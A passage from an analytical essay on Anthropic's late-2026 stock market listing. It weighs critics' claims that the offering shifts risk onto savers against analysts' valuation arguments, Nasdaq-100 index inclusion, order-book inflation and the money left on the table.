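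A week later, in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street* (2026), Scherer addressed the objection that a failed offering might set off the crash he feared. AI stocks and bonds had been sliding for weeks, and the IPO of Firmus, an Australian company that leases out AI chips, had just collapsed after it sought a valuation of more than 500 times its yearly revenue. Scherer granted that a crash could be devastating and that a successful listing might restore confidence for a time. But he argued that success would not fix the weaknesses of Anthropic or the industry. The crash would still come, and the listing would "simply transfer risk from Silicon Valley and Wall Street to ordinary people".

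The first half of that answer goes too far. The share sales nearly doubled Anthropic's cash, and a company with about $248 billion can keep paying its bills through a longer run of bad quarters. The second half is stronger. If Anthropic fails, suppliers and lenders have a claim on what is left before shareholders do. The new shareholders' money therefore protects the companies that sell Anthropic computing power. This is a transfer of risk in exactly Scherer's sense, although it also makes failure less likely. Suppliers took on some risk too, since they were most of the buyers in the private placement.

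Grace Blakeley, a British writer on economics, focused on the sellers. Her *Anthropic's IPO and the Danger to All of Us* (2026) appeared on 18 November, before any shares had traded, and predicted a guaranteed payday for the company, its founders and its bankers. *Heads they win. Tails you lose* (Blakeley, 2026) followed on 21 November, with the shares at around $85. It argued that a bubble moves wealth upwards before it bursts, because early investors sell to latecomers while prices are high. Anthropic raised cash cheaply. Its banks earned fees that grow with the size of a deal, whether or not the buyers later lose money. Each co-founder sold $280 million of shares at the offer price and kept a stake worth about $23 billion at the first day's close.

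The seven co-founders received $280 million each, or $1.96 billion of the $2 billion that went to existing holders in the offering. Blakeley is right that $280 million is a fortune whatever the shares do next. But each founder sold only about 1.4% of their holding, too little to protect them much if they believed the shares were overpriced. Employees and directors had more freedom to sell from the first day. Landymore blamed the 12% fall on 20 November on insiders cashing in, but didn't say how many shares they sold. The Nasdaq fell 3.7% that day, so insider selling was at most part of the cause.

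Blakeley's best evidence on price is a *Financial Times* figure showing that the ten largest IPOs of 2026 had fallen by an average of 20.5% from their offer prices. SpaceX had soared at first but was also below its offer price. These declines are not independent evidence, because the ten companies listed in the same nervous market, but they do suggest that buyers of large new listings had been paying too much that year. Blakeley also expected Anthropic's shares to keep falling over the coming weeks. They did for a few days, then rose to close at $121.04 on 3 December.

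The American economist Dean Baker was more careful about timing, but no milder in tone. Baker (2026), in *Welcome to Anthropic's IPO*, called 19 November "Sucker's Day", arguing that most customers will find cheaper AI good enough, so Anthropic will struggle to cover its computing costs. Michael Hiltzik of the *Los Angeles Times* had made a similar joke in June in *How the coming AI-related IPOs could puncture the AI bubble*, reminding investors of the gamblers' saying that a player who can't spot the mark at the table is the mark.

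Baker also conceded that share prices often have little to do with reality, and gave Tesla as an example. It was then worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly 470 times the $3.2 billion or so he expected it to earn in 2026, and its profits had peaked in 2023. If Anthropic is overpriced in the way Baker thinks Tesla is, late buyers may be able to sell to even later ones for years. The losses that Scherer and Blakeley describe require the price to fall while the public holds the shares, and the argument doesn't establish when that will happen.

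### How savers come to own the shares

An index is a list of companies with a weight for each, and an index fund is meant to give its customers the return on that list. The fund's managers don't judge the companies. When a company joins the index, they sell a little of everything else and buy its shares at the market price, usually close to when the change takes effect. Many American workers own such funds through workplace retirement accounts, where part of each pay cheque goes into a fund from the employer's menu, often the default one. A worker can come to own part of Anthropic this way without placing an order for its shares.

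The Nasdaq-100 covers 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq. Nasdaq announced on 3 December that Anthropic would join the index before trading opens on 21 December. Under its Fast Entry rules, a newly listed company big enough to rank among the index's largest members can join after as few as 15 trading days, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). Anthropic's fifteenth trading day is 10 December, but its entry coincides with the yearly revision of the whole index. SpaceX had used the same rules a few months earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

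More than 200 funds and similar products, together holding over $800 billion, track the index. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reported market estimates that these funds would have to buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares, including $4.5 billion for the Invesco QQQ alone. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100*, cited a lower estimate of $4.6 billion from Bloomberg Intelligence. The press reported both figures second-hand and without explaining the method, so they are reliable for little more than the order of magnitude. The table shows what they imply at the closing price on 3 December.

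| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced buying | $4.6 billion | $6 billion |
| Number of shares at $121.04 | 38 million | 50 million |
| Compared with the shares sold in the public offering | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Compared with the shares the lock-up releases on 15 December | 13% | 16% |
| Anthropic shares in a $10,000 fund holding | about $58 | about $75 |

The index funds will buy from anyone who wants to sell, whether that is an investor who got shares in the offering, a trader who bought them recently, or a member of Anthropic's staff. Six days before the funds need their shares, existing holders become free to sell up to 303 million more shares. If they sold all of them, the funds could buy only about a sixth, so this round of forced buying is far too small to let insiders cash out.

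Later rounds of buying could be larger. A weight of well under 1% is small for a company with a market value of about $1.6 trillion, probably because index providers often discount shares that outsiders cannot yet trade, and existing holders still own most of Anthropic. If so, the weight will rise as those holders sell, and index funds will have to buy more. These estimates exclude purchases by funds that follow broader indexes, which have their own rules and timetables.

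Traders know the date of the forced buying in advance, so they can buy shares before 21 December and try to sell them to the funds at a higher price, at savers' expense. However, AiSeek found no good evidence that joining the index will lift the price. Anthropic's shares rose 8% on 3 December, but Nasdaq did not announce the entry until that evening. The announcement therefore did not cause the rise, although anyone who had read the rules could have guessed that Anthropic would join.

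If Anthropic's shares became worthless, a saver with $10,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund would lose at most about $75 directly. On 20 November alone, when Anthropic was not yet in the index, a fund that moved with the Nasdaq lost $370 on the same $10,000. Savers' exposure to AI comes overwhelmingly from the chip makers and cloud companies that their funds already hold. Amazon alone owns 14.6% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $236 billion on 3 December, or roughly 40 times what the Nasdaq-100 funds are expected to buy. Anyone with an American index fund therefore had a small interest in Anthropic long before it listed.

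So the listing itself moves much less risk onto savers than Scherer suggests, and the wider worry about their exposure to AI is better founded than the worry about this one company. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, emphasised the wider worry. Its *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) started from the premise that people can bear the risks of an AI downturn without owning any AI stocks. Someone laid off in a recession that began with cancelled data centres would lose far more than $75.

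### What the offer price did for buyers

Every sale of shares moves risk from one owner to another, and a fair price compensates the buyer for taking it. To conclude that the public got a bad deal, Reich and Scherer therefore need an argument beyond the transfer of risk that the price is too high, such as Baker's about cheap competitors or New Constructs' about future profits. Savers in index funds, though, cannot refuse the shares, because the funds buy them even if other investors have pushed the price too high.

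The record up to 3 December does not fit the picture of insiders fleecing the public very well. The founders and the company sold at $83 on a day when the market was willing to pay $97 or more, so they got less than they could have. How well the buyers did depends on when they bought:

| Bought | Price paid | Result at about $85 (20 November) | Result at $121.04 (3 December) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
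| In the offering | $83 | up 2% | up 46% |
| At the first day's peak | $111.50 | down 24% | up 9% |
| At the first day's close | $97 | down 12% | up 25% |

Blakeley wrote when the figures in the middle column were current, and she was right that people who had bought at the peak had large paper losses. Two weeks later even they were ahead. These figures don't show whether the shares are worth $121, and a fall in the price could turn every gain in the last column into a loss. But they rule out the claim that the offer price had already cost the public money.

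A fairer complaint is about who got shares at $83. Individuals reportedly ordered $115 billion to $120 billion of them and institutions more than $500 billion, according to Moveable Feed's *The AI Boom Meets Its First Serious Reckoning* (2026). The offering came to $81 billion before the extra shares, so most orders went largely unfilled. Many people who wanted shares had to buy them on the exchange, at up to $111.50, from investors who had got them in the offering. The first day's trading therefore moved money mainly from one group of outside investors to another. Savers in index funds will pay whatever the price is around 21 December. If it stays near $121, they will pay 46% more than the investors who got shares in the offering.

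SpaceX entered the Nasdaq-100 by the same fast route, and by 21 November its shares had fallen below their offer price. If the funds bought while the price was still high, their savers have lost money on the shares.

Defenders of the listing can point out that individuals chose to place more than $115 billion of orders, although some will have ordered more than they wanted because they expected to get only a fraction. They can also argue that if Anthropic had stayed private and prospered, the gains would have gone to its staff, venture investors and a few large technology companies. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic's IPO Means for the Economy* (2026) discusses how the public could get a share of AI's wealth. Owning the shares is one way. On the first day of trading, the *Washington Post* ran an opinion piece that RealClearPolitics listed as *Anthropic IPO Is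 Worth Celebrating. So Is Fed's Caution* (2026).

However, the richest tenth of American households own most of the shares that households hold, so even with broad ownership through index funds, most households would get only a small share of Anthropic's gains. The same fact also weakens the critics' case, since the rich would bear most of the direct losses in a crash, and ordinary people would suffer mainly through their jobs.

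### Scrutiny, audits and the SEC

A listing also forces a company to publish information it could otherwise keep private. In July, *updating our ai bubble call*, from the economics newsletter econjared, predicted that investors would get a much clearer view of what the AI companies earn and lose. Pessimists would also be able to sell the shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and profiting if they can buy them back for less. While Anthropic was private, people who thought it overvalued could do little except not invest, but now they can push the price down by short selling.

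According to the newsletter, this did not make a crash less likely. Investors may forgive a company for losing billions more easily while it is private than after it lists, and the newsletter cited research that partly blamed expiring lock-ups for the end of the dot-com boom. But if a price is too high, savers are better off if pessimists can act early, before index funds have bought more.

Scherer's own case depends on this kind of disclosure. His most striking figure, nearly $900 billion of spending commitments, comes from footnotes in the documents that Anthropic had to file to sell shares. If the SEC had stopped companies like Anthropic from listing, he and everyone else would have to rely on leaks.

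He objects that the filings still reveal too little. Anthropic's auditors had not audited the 2026 results, which is normal for a company that lists in the middle of its financial year. Auditors usually give such figures a lighter review. The lack of an audit matters more at Anthropic than elsewhere because the company has grown so fast. Of its $37.8 billion in revenue from January 2025 to September 2026, 88% falls in the unaudited months. This is a reason to treat the figures with some caution, but it is not evidence that any of them are false.

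It is a weaker reason for blocking the sale. The SEC's job is to make sure a prospectus gives investors the facts, including the alarming ones, and investors then judge whether the shares are worth buying. Reich's distrust of the regulators is more relevant, because disclosure rules do little good if nobody enforces them. American investors can also sue over false statements in a prospectus, which gives them some protection under any administration. But they generally can't sue over losses from a risk that the company described accurately, and Anthropic described its commitments.

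Disclosure helps least the savers Reich and Scherer are concerned about, who invest through index funds. An index fund does not buy fewer shares when a filing reveals a risk. Its customers rely on other investors to read the filings and move the price, and for now those investors are trading only a small part of the company. The first audited figures for 2026 are due with the annual report in early 2027, weeks after the Nasdaq-100 funds have to buy.

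## The case for the price

The complaint that the listing hands savers the risk is valid only if the price was too high, and many people who value shares professionally thought it was too low. On 24 November the shares closed at $81.92, just under the offer price. *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’* (Chittum, 2026) takes both quoted phrases in its title from Scott Berg, an analyst at the investment bank Needham.

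### Growth, cheaper computing and customers who stay

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, set out the company's argument in a podcast interview in May 2026, just after run-rate revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about four months. According to a summary of Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), he attributed the growth to the very high returns from having the best model, especially among business customers. He argued that each new model can do kinds of work the previous one couldn't, so it opens new markets and improves Anthropic's position in existing ones.

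Rao also said that nine of the ten largest American companies were customers and that net dollar retention was above 500% on an annualised basis, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Net dollar retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year earlier, counting those who left as zero. At 500%, sales would quintuple in a year without any new customers. But "annualised" means that Rao extrapolated from growth over a shorter period. If existing customers raise their spending by half in three months, compounding that over four quarters gives 506%. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, estimated in June that the figure was 140%, or 170% at most. Even 140% is very good, since sales to existing customers would grow 40% a year.

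The argument about cost has firmer support. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculated from the prospectus that computing costs had fallen to 48 cents per dollar of revenue by the second quarter of 2026. Rao attributed the fall to flexibility. Claude runs on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic can switch capacity between serving customers, training new models and internal work, so less of it sits idle. The cost rose again to about 58 cents in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra. Anthropic blamed the rise on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

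Two parts of Rao's case are in tension. Customers who pay so much for the best model have a reason to leave when a rival has it, but they should stay through a weak period if they have built Claude into their work. The third quarter was a modest test of whether they would stay. Mowshowitz thought that Claude had lost ground to OpenAI's models, and growth slowed sharply, but revenue still rose by about 45% in three months. That is better evidence of loyalty than the retention figure, although one quarter is a short time for a large company to change suppliers.

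### The analysts who stayed positive

A price target is an analyst's estimate of a share's future price, usually about a year ahead. The table lists the main targets and the share price when each was set.

| Firm | Date | Share price | Target | Implied gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needham | 19 November | $83.00 (offer price) | $150 | 81% |
| Wedbush | 23 November | $87.64 | $120 | 37% |
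| Canaccord Genuity | 24 November | $87.64 (previous close) | $135 | 54% |
| Oppenheimer | by 24 November | $87.64 (previous close) | probably $150 | 71% |
| Baird | about 1 December | about $110 | about $125 | 13% |
| Average of all analysts | 2 December | $109.92 | $131.09 | 19% |

The Oppenheimer figure is an inference. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) named Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush as the brokers who stayed positive and put the highest of three new targets at $150. New Street Research, Melius Research and Citizens had recommended the shares before trading began. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reported that the shares still fell as much as 9% on the morning of 24 November.

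The analysts' main argument is that companies will pay Anthropic out of their wage budgets rather than their software budgets. David Hynes of Canaccord expects this to happen as AI moves from helping employees to doing their work. Current customers spend little compared with what they could automate, according to Sina Finance's *Canaccord首次覆盖Anthropic给予“买入”评级* (2026). According to CFi.CN's *华尔街力挺AI黑马Anthropic 目标价150美元* (2026), Needham thinks the AI market could reach 10% of the $56 trillion that the world spends on labour each year, or $5.6 trillion. Wedbush called the shares "the clearest public way to own frontier AI", meaning the most capable models.

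If Needham is right about the size of the market, even the $3.6 trillion of revenue that New Constructs presented as absurd would be less than two thirds of that market. But not all the wages a technology replaces become revenue for its seller. Suppose Claude can do work for which a company used to pay $100,000. If a rival's model does it equally well for $5,000, Anthropic can't charge much more than that, and the customer saves about $95,000. The wage bill is an upper limit on the market, and how far the market falls below it depends on competition. Hynes recognised this, and named as the main risks whether Anthropic's advantage would last and its huge computing commitments.

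Berg also compared Anthropic with Facebook, which listed at $38 in May 2012 and fell to $17.55 by September. It got back above $38 only in the summer of 2013, after showing that it could make money from advertising on phones. The example shows that a fall below the offer price is a poor guide to a company's future, but people don't cite the many companies that fell after listing and never recovered. Facebook was also worth only about $104 billion at its offer price, so it had far more room to grow than a company that starts at $1.5 trillion.

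### From $133 billion of revenue to $150 a share

Analysts often value a fast-growing company by multiplying a forecast of its revenue:

Target price = forecast revenue × multiple of revenue ÷ number of shares

Goldman Sachs forecasts revenue of $52 billion in 2026 and $136 billion in 2027, Chittum reported. Needham expects revenue to grow 156%, which would bring it to $133 billion in 2027 if Goldman's 2026 forecast is right. At Needham's target of $150 a share, the 18.07 billion fully diluted shares would be worth $2.71 trillion, or 20.4 times that revenue. This multiple is calculated from the target, and Needham may have used a different one. Canaccord's target implies 18 times the same revenue, and Wedbush's implies 16 times.

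The target is sensitive to both revenue and the multiple. If revenue only doubles in 2027, as New Constructs assumed, it reaches $104 billion, and a multiple of 20.4 gives $117 a share. But investors pay high multiples because they expect fast growth, so slower growth would probably reduce the multiple too. At 15 times revenue, the target would be $86, barely above the offer price.

The revenue forecast is reasonable. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion on 31 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). To take in $136 billion in 2027, Anthropic needs its run rate to grow 6% to 7% a month after October. It grew 4% to 5% a month in August and September, and 14% in October. The required rate is between those two, but Anthropic would have to sustain it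 for more than a year on a much larger base. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that growth would slow, possibly by a lot.

Defending the offer price does not require a high multiple of revenue. In the simple illustration used above to test New Constructs' figures, a buyer at $83 who wants 10% a year needs Anthropic to earn $141 billion in 2035. At a 20% margin, that takes about $705 billion of revenue. Revenue would have to grow 23% a year from Goldman's 2027 forecast through 2035, or 27% a year from New Constructs' lower one. Few large companies have grown that fast for so long, but both rates are far below the 56% a year that New Constructs attached to the $2 trillion valuation.

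This is probably the best argument that $83 was a fair price, but its weak point is the assumed 20% margin. With a 10% margin, revenue would have to grow by 34% a year, and Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter was slightly below zero. The argument also gets weaker as the share price rises. A buyer at $121.04, the closing price on 3 December, needs revenue to grow by 29% a year even with a 20% margin.

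### Eleven times sales, or 326 times

Supporters also argue that Anthropic was cheap compared with other AI companies. The usual measure is the price-to-sales multiple, a company's value divided by a year's revenue, because profits at such companies are often too small or erratic to compare. Anthropic's multiple depends heavily on which year's revenue is used.

| Revenue figure | Amount | Multiple at $83, shares outstanding | Multiple at $83, fully diluted | Multiple at $121.04, fully diluted |
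| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion | 241 | 326 | 475 |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | 31 | 42 | 62 |
| Goldman's forecast for 2026 | $52 billion | 21 | 29 | 42 |
| Run rate on 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | 14 | 19 | 27 |
| Goldman's forecast for 2027 | $136 billion | 8 | 11 | 16 |

In August, Anthropic's backers hoped for a price of 43 times run-rate revenue. Dina noted that this was less than the roughly 55 times at which the software company Palantir and the cloud company Nebius had traded that year. By that comparison, even the price that New Constructs attacked looked moderate. One backer went further and called 30 times revenue the "incredibly low end", which would make the company worth $3 trillion. That figure assumes revenue of $100 billion, which even the run rate had not reached by the end of October.

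Valuing companies on their run rates makes the fastest-growing one look relatively cheap. If the figure of 55 refers to past sales, the fair comparison for August uses Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, about $19.7 billion. On that measure, $2 trillion was about 100 times sales, nearly twice the multiple for Palantir and Nebius. By November, revenue had risen and the price had fallen, so the offer price was 42 times past sales, which compares well with 55. At $121.04, the multiple was 62. Palantir's and Nebius's multiples will have changed too, since AI shares had a bad autumn.

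The effect is stronger in the comparison with SpaceX, which listed in June at a value of $1.77 trillion. Reuters had reported in January that SpaceX took in $15 billion to $16 billion in 2025, before it absorbed xAI, which puts its IPO at between 110 and 120 times that year's sales. Anthropic was nearly three times as expensive as SpaceX relative to 2025 revenue, but much cheaper relative to revenue over the latest twelve months, because its sales had multiplied while SpaceX grew at a more ordinary pace. The second comparison is more sensible, since investors in November were buying a company with far higher sales than it had in 2025.

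A favourable comparison only shows that Anthropic was cheap relative to other AI shares. If they were all overpriced, a share at a 20% discount to them could be overpriced too. SpaceX had already dropped below its offer price when people were making the comparison. A dollar of revenue is also worth less to Anthropic's shareholders than to Palantir's, because Palantir's software costs much less to run.

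### What $600 billion of orders shows

Institutions ordered more than $500 billion of stock and individuals ordered $115 billion to $120 billion, together between seven and eight times the $81 billion on sale. Institutions had ordered less than half as much SpaceX stock, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic IPO获散户投资者约1150亿至1200亿美元认购需求*. Several single orders were for $10 billion or more, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders, Pricing at Top of Range* (2026). Supporters called this demand a vote of confidence.

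But the orders were not binding, and investors had good reason to exaggerate them. When a deal is scarce, the banks give each investor only part of what they ask for, so an investor who wants $100 million of shares and expects to get a fifth of the order asks for $500 million. For investors as a whole:

Total orders = what investors really want ÷ the fraction they expect to get

If investors want $120 billion of shares and expect to receive a fifth of what they order, they will order $600 billion. The banks have only $81 billion to give out, so they fill 13.6% of each order. Had investors foreseen that, they would have ordered about $885 billion and received only 9.2% of it. As long as they want even slightly more than is on sale, the total can keep growing in this way. Investors hold back mainly because they might receive their whole order, which would leave a fund with far more of one company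 than it wanted. The same $600 billion could have come from investors who wanted exactly $81 billion and guessed the fraction correctly. A full order book therefore shows that the shares would sell, but very little about how many more shares investors would have bought.

The incentive was strong in Anthropic's case. The Straits Times reported that, a week before pricing, bankers were telling investors that existing backers would get priority and that some buyers would get less than they expected. Some investors were already offering parts of their expected allocations to others for a fee. Those shares counted as demand, although the investors who ordered them did not intend to keep them.

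The orders from individuals are even weaker evidence of value. Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the offering for them, about $16 billion, so they asked for at least seven times what was available. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) quotes a PitchBook analyst who described their money as "less sensitive to price". If individuals would have placed the same orders at $60 or $100, those orders aren't evidence that $83 was the right price.

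In *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, Ehsan (2026) gave an earlier and lower count of orders and put more weight on what the banks did. The banks raised the number of shares by 19% and set the price above the range, and banks usually do both only if they expect demand to last beyond the first trade. Ehsan suggested watching whether they would also exercise the over-allotment option. They exercised all of it by the second day of trading, and on the fourth day the shares fell below $83. Dina reported that a former head of share offerings at Bank of America called the early exercise "somewhat opportunistic". So the banks judged demand well enough to sell the shares but not to predict the price a week later.

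### Who may recommend the shares, and when

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each underwrote 20.5% of the offering and earned $113 million, according to Chittum (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*. JPMorgan and Citigroup each underwrote 10% and earned about $55 million, and Bank of America underwrote 3%. The revenue forecast that supporters quote most comes from one of the two banks that earned the most from selling the shares. That is a reason to check the forecast against other evidence, and both Needham's forecast and the October run rate are consistent with it.

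American regulators have tried to separate analysts from investment bankers since the early 2000s, when investigators found that some analysts at large banks had privately mocked internet shares they were recommending to the public. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, has a rule (Rule 2241) that bars banks from tying an analyst's pay to a particular deal or promising a company favourable research to win its business. The rule also forbids any firm that took part in an IPO to publish research on the company for ten days afterwards. Most underwriters wait 25 days, because dealers must give buyers of the new shares a prospectus during that period and a research report could count as an improper substitute for it.

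For Anthropic, the ten days ended on 29 November. Needham, Wedbush, Canaccord and Oppenheimer almost certainly did not help to sell the shares, because they all published before then and the rule bars underwriters from doing so. Baird published its recommendation after the ten days but well within the 25, so it probably did not help to sell the shares either, though it could have.

Firms outside the deal have interests too. Brokers earn commissions when clients trade, their analysts want access to Anthropic's managers, and many would like a part in the next large offering, such as OpenAI's, which may come next year. Anthropic limited its own banks to teams of four and kept those bankers off OpenAI's business for six months, as Dina reported from Reuters. Few banks want to offend a client that can insist on such terms.

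*Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) reports that 14 of 17 analysts recommended buying the shares, three were neutral and none recommended selling. Analysts rarely tell clients to sell a large company, so the absence of sell ratings means little. The analysts' price targets are more informative. By 3 December the shares had risen above Wedbush's target and were 8% below the average target. Wedbush would have to raise its estimate of Anthropic's value or stop recommending the shares. Moadel also noted that Anthropic's finance chief, Rao, had sold $75 million of stock. Executives who receive most of their pay in shares often sell some, and the sale is hard to interpret without knowing how much stock Rao kept.

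The underwriters' analysts will probably start publishing around 14 December, the day before the next lock-up release. FINRA used to bar a deal's lead banks from publishing research close to the end of a lock-up, but dropped that restriction in 2015.

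## Measured readings: Fortune, Institutional Investor and Aswath Damodaran

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, 17.1% above the offer price. In *Fortune* early the next morning, 20 November, Tully took the gain as proof that investors wanted the shares and that Anthropic had charged too little for them. He called the debut "a strong vote of confidence" for Wall Street's AI bulls and wrote that it had dispelled, for now, the fear that investors were losing faith in the technology's profitability. But he thought the bulls were ignoring a cost of roughly $20 billion.

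### The $20 billion that Anthropic did not raise

Finance researchers call this cost money left on the table:

Money left on the table = (first-day closing price − offer price) × number of shares sold

Jay Ritter supplied the estimate. The rise of $14.17 a share applies to all the shares Anthropic sold at $83, including those in the private placement and the over-allotment.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Left on the table |
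| --- | --- | --- |
| Public offering | 980 million | $13.9 billion |
| Private placement | 313 million | $4.4 billion |
| Over-allotment option | 147 million | $2.1 billion |
| Total | 1.44 billion | $20.4 billion |

Existing holders sold 23.6 million of the shares in the public offering, so they lost about $0.3 billion of the total. Anthropic gave up about $20.1 billion, or 17 cents for every dollar it raised.

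The article's own figure for the public offering is $14.337 billion, $450 million more than the price and share count imply. The most likely explanation is a slightly different closing price. A rise of $14.63, to $97.63, gives $14.337 billion to the nearest million, so Ritter may have used a trade from around the close, or somebody may have mistyped two digits. This is only a guess, since about one random figure in ten would also match a rise in whole cents. The discrepancy hardly changes the total, which is $20.9 billion with the higher figure.

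SpaceX's shares jumped 19.2% on their first day in June, which left $14.4 billion on the table, or about $16.6 billion if its banks also sold a full 15% of extra shares. Anthropic gave up $16.0 billion in its public offering, extra shares included, so its record probably depends on the private placement. The private placement is also the easiest part of the estimate to question, because the seven companies agreed to pay the offer price before anyone knew where the shares would trade, and it's hard to say whether they would have paid $97. They did not accept inferior shares in return for the lower price, since Class N shares turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them.

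Tully suggests that a Dutch auction would have raised more money. In such an auction, investors each state how many shares they want and at what price, and all buyers pay the highest price at which the whole issue sells. Google used a version of this method in 2004, and its shares still rose 18% on the first day. An auction price must be low enough to sell every share, whereas a closing price depends only on the people trading that afternoon. Investors who missed out in the offering can push the closing price well above what the buyer of the last of 1.44 billion shares would pay.

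The estimate also depends heavily on which day's price is used. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*, reported for the same magazine that the shares had dropped to about $86 before noon on 20 November. At that price, the money left on the table was $4.3 billion. At the 24 November close of $81.92, buyers had overpaid by $1.6 billion, and at $121.04 on 3 December, Anthropic would seem to have given away $55 billion. Researchers use the first day's close because later prices reflect news that nobody had when the company sold the shares. That convention is sensible, but Anthropic might still not have been able to collect the $20 billion. Nolan also put the first-day high at $115.10. The $111.50 that some reports treated as the peak was the opening price.

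In 2002 Ritter and Tim Loughran argued that companies put up with such losses because founders weigh the money they lose against their newly discovered wealth. The first-day rise accounted for $3.4 billion of each Anthropic co-founder's $23 billion stake. Each co-founder's share of the forgone $20 billion was only about $360 million.

The banks have their own reasons to set a low price. Tully points out that clients who receive cheap shares tend to repay the bank in trading commissions. Banks may care more about that income when their fees are low, and according to Ritter they earned no fee on the over-allotment shares.

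The first-day rise is weak evidence against a bubble. Over the past four decades, American IPOs have risen by an average of a little under 20% on their first day. In 1999 and 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, the average was about 65%. Anthropic's percentage rise was ordinary, and the dollar amount was a record only because the sale was so large. The rise showed investors' confidence, but most of it had gone less than nine hours after the article appeared.

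### What the hedge funds paid

Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Anticipate Anthropic IPO*, by Stephen Taub, appeared on 27 October, the day after Anthropic published its prospectus. Taub reports that hedge funds, which invest for institutions and wealthy people under fewer restrictions than ordinary funds, are looking forward to a windfall. He doesn't judge whether the company is a bubble. He singles out two funds, Coatue Management and D1 Capital Partners. D1 took part in all four funding rounds below, while Coatue joined in the second and helped lead the last two.

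| Funding round | Money raised | Value of Anthropic | Each $1 invested, at $83 a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | about $18 |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | about $6.50 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | about $3.40 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | about $1.40 |

The last column is a rough calculation that divides the $1.5 trillion fully diluted value at the offer price by the earlier value, then adjusts for the shares Anthropic issued in the later rounds and the offering. New stock for employees would reduce the gains somewhat.

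An eighteenfold gain in 20 months could come from a bubble or from a business that grew about as fast as its price. Taub's figures allow a partial check. Revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million, or $3.1 billion annualized, so the September 2025 round valued Anthropic at 58 times its sales. A year later, second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or $46 billion annualized, and the May 2026 valuation was 21 times that. The offer price valued the company at 19 times its October run rate. Investors paid less for each dollar of sales as the company grew, which is the opposite of what happens when enthusiasm alone drives a price up. Those who accepted the high multiple in 2025 were betting on rapid growth, and they were right.

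The funding rounds are weaker evidence that the price was right because the same funds kept investing. When Coatue helped lead a round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, it also raised the stated value of the shares it had bought at valuations of $183 billion and $380 billion. That gives a fund a reason to accept a high price, although it still has to pay for the new shares.

Institutional Investor noted that the prospectus lists no hedge fund or venture capital firm with 5% or more of the shares. At the offer price, 5% of the shares outstanding would be worth about $55 billion. Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, counts 148 investors in about 20 funding rounds. With ownership this scattered, no single fund's decision to sell should determine the share price, though many funds could still sell at once.

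### Pricing a company and valuing it

There are two ways to decide what to pay for an asset such as a house. One is to look at what similar houses in the street have sold for, which shows what the house would fetch today. The other is to add up the rent it will bring in, less repairs, and reduce the total to reflect the wait and the risk. This second method shows whether the house is worth owning at today's price, and only it would reveal that everyone in the street had overpaid.

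Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, calls the first approach pricing and the second valuing. In October he argued that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI at their offerings rather than value them, and would rely on what he called buzzy metrics, such as annualised run rates. Most of the brokers' case is pricing in this sense, including a target of 20 times next year's revenue and a comparison with Palantir. New Constructs' reverse discounted cash flow analysis is a form of valuing. In its strictest sense, "bubble" means overpricing, or a price above value, so anyone who calls Anthropic a bubble in that sense has to attempt a valuation first.

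Damodaran (2026) published *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* two days after the prospectus came out, "at the risk of being called hopelessly wrong by both bulls and bears". He found the 416-page document long and full of distractions, and sorted its contents by how an optimist and a pessimist would read them.

On growth, the optimist could point to about 1,900 business customers who spend more than $1 million a year on Claude, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. The pessimist could reply that five customers provide a quarter of the revenue and that growth slowed in the third quarter. On risk, Anthropic argues that customers will not abandon Claude once they have built it into their operations. Damodaran thought this had not been fully tested, since companies may cut AI spending in bad times. He gave the company's credit rating as BB+, one step below investment grade.

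He also put the operating loss for the first half of 2026 at more than $8 billion. That figure appears to be the net loss of $80.7 billion minus the $72 billion charge on the convertible notes. If so, it may still include other non-operating items, and it is hard to reconcile with the $974 million operating profit that Anthropic reported for the second quarter. The starting loss makes little difference to the valuation, which depends mostly on results in the 2030s.

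### The story and the inputs

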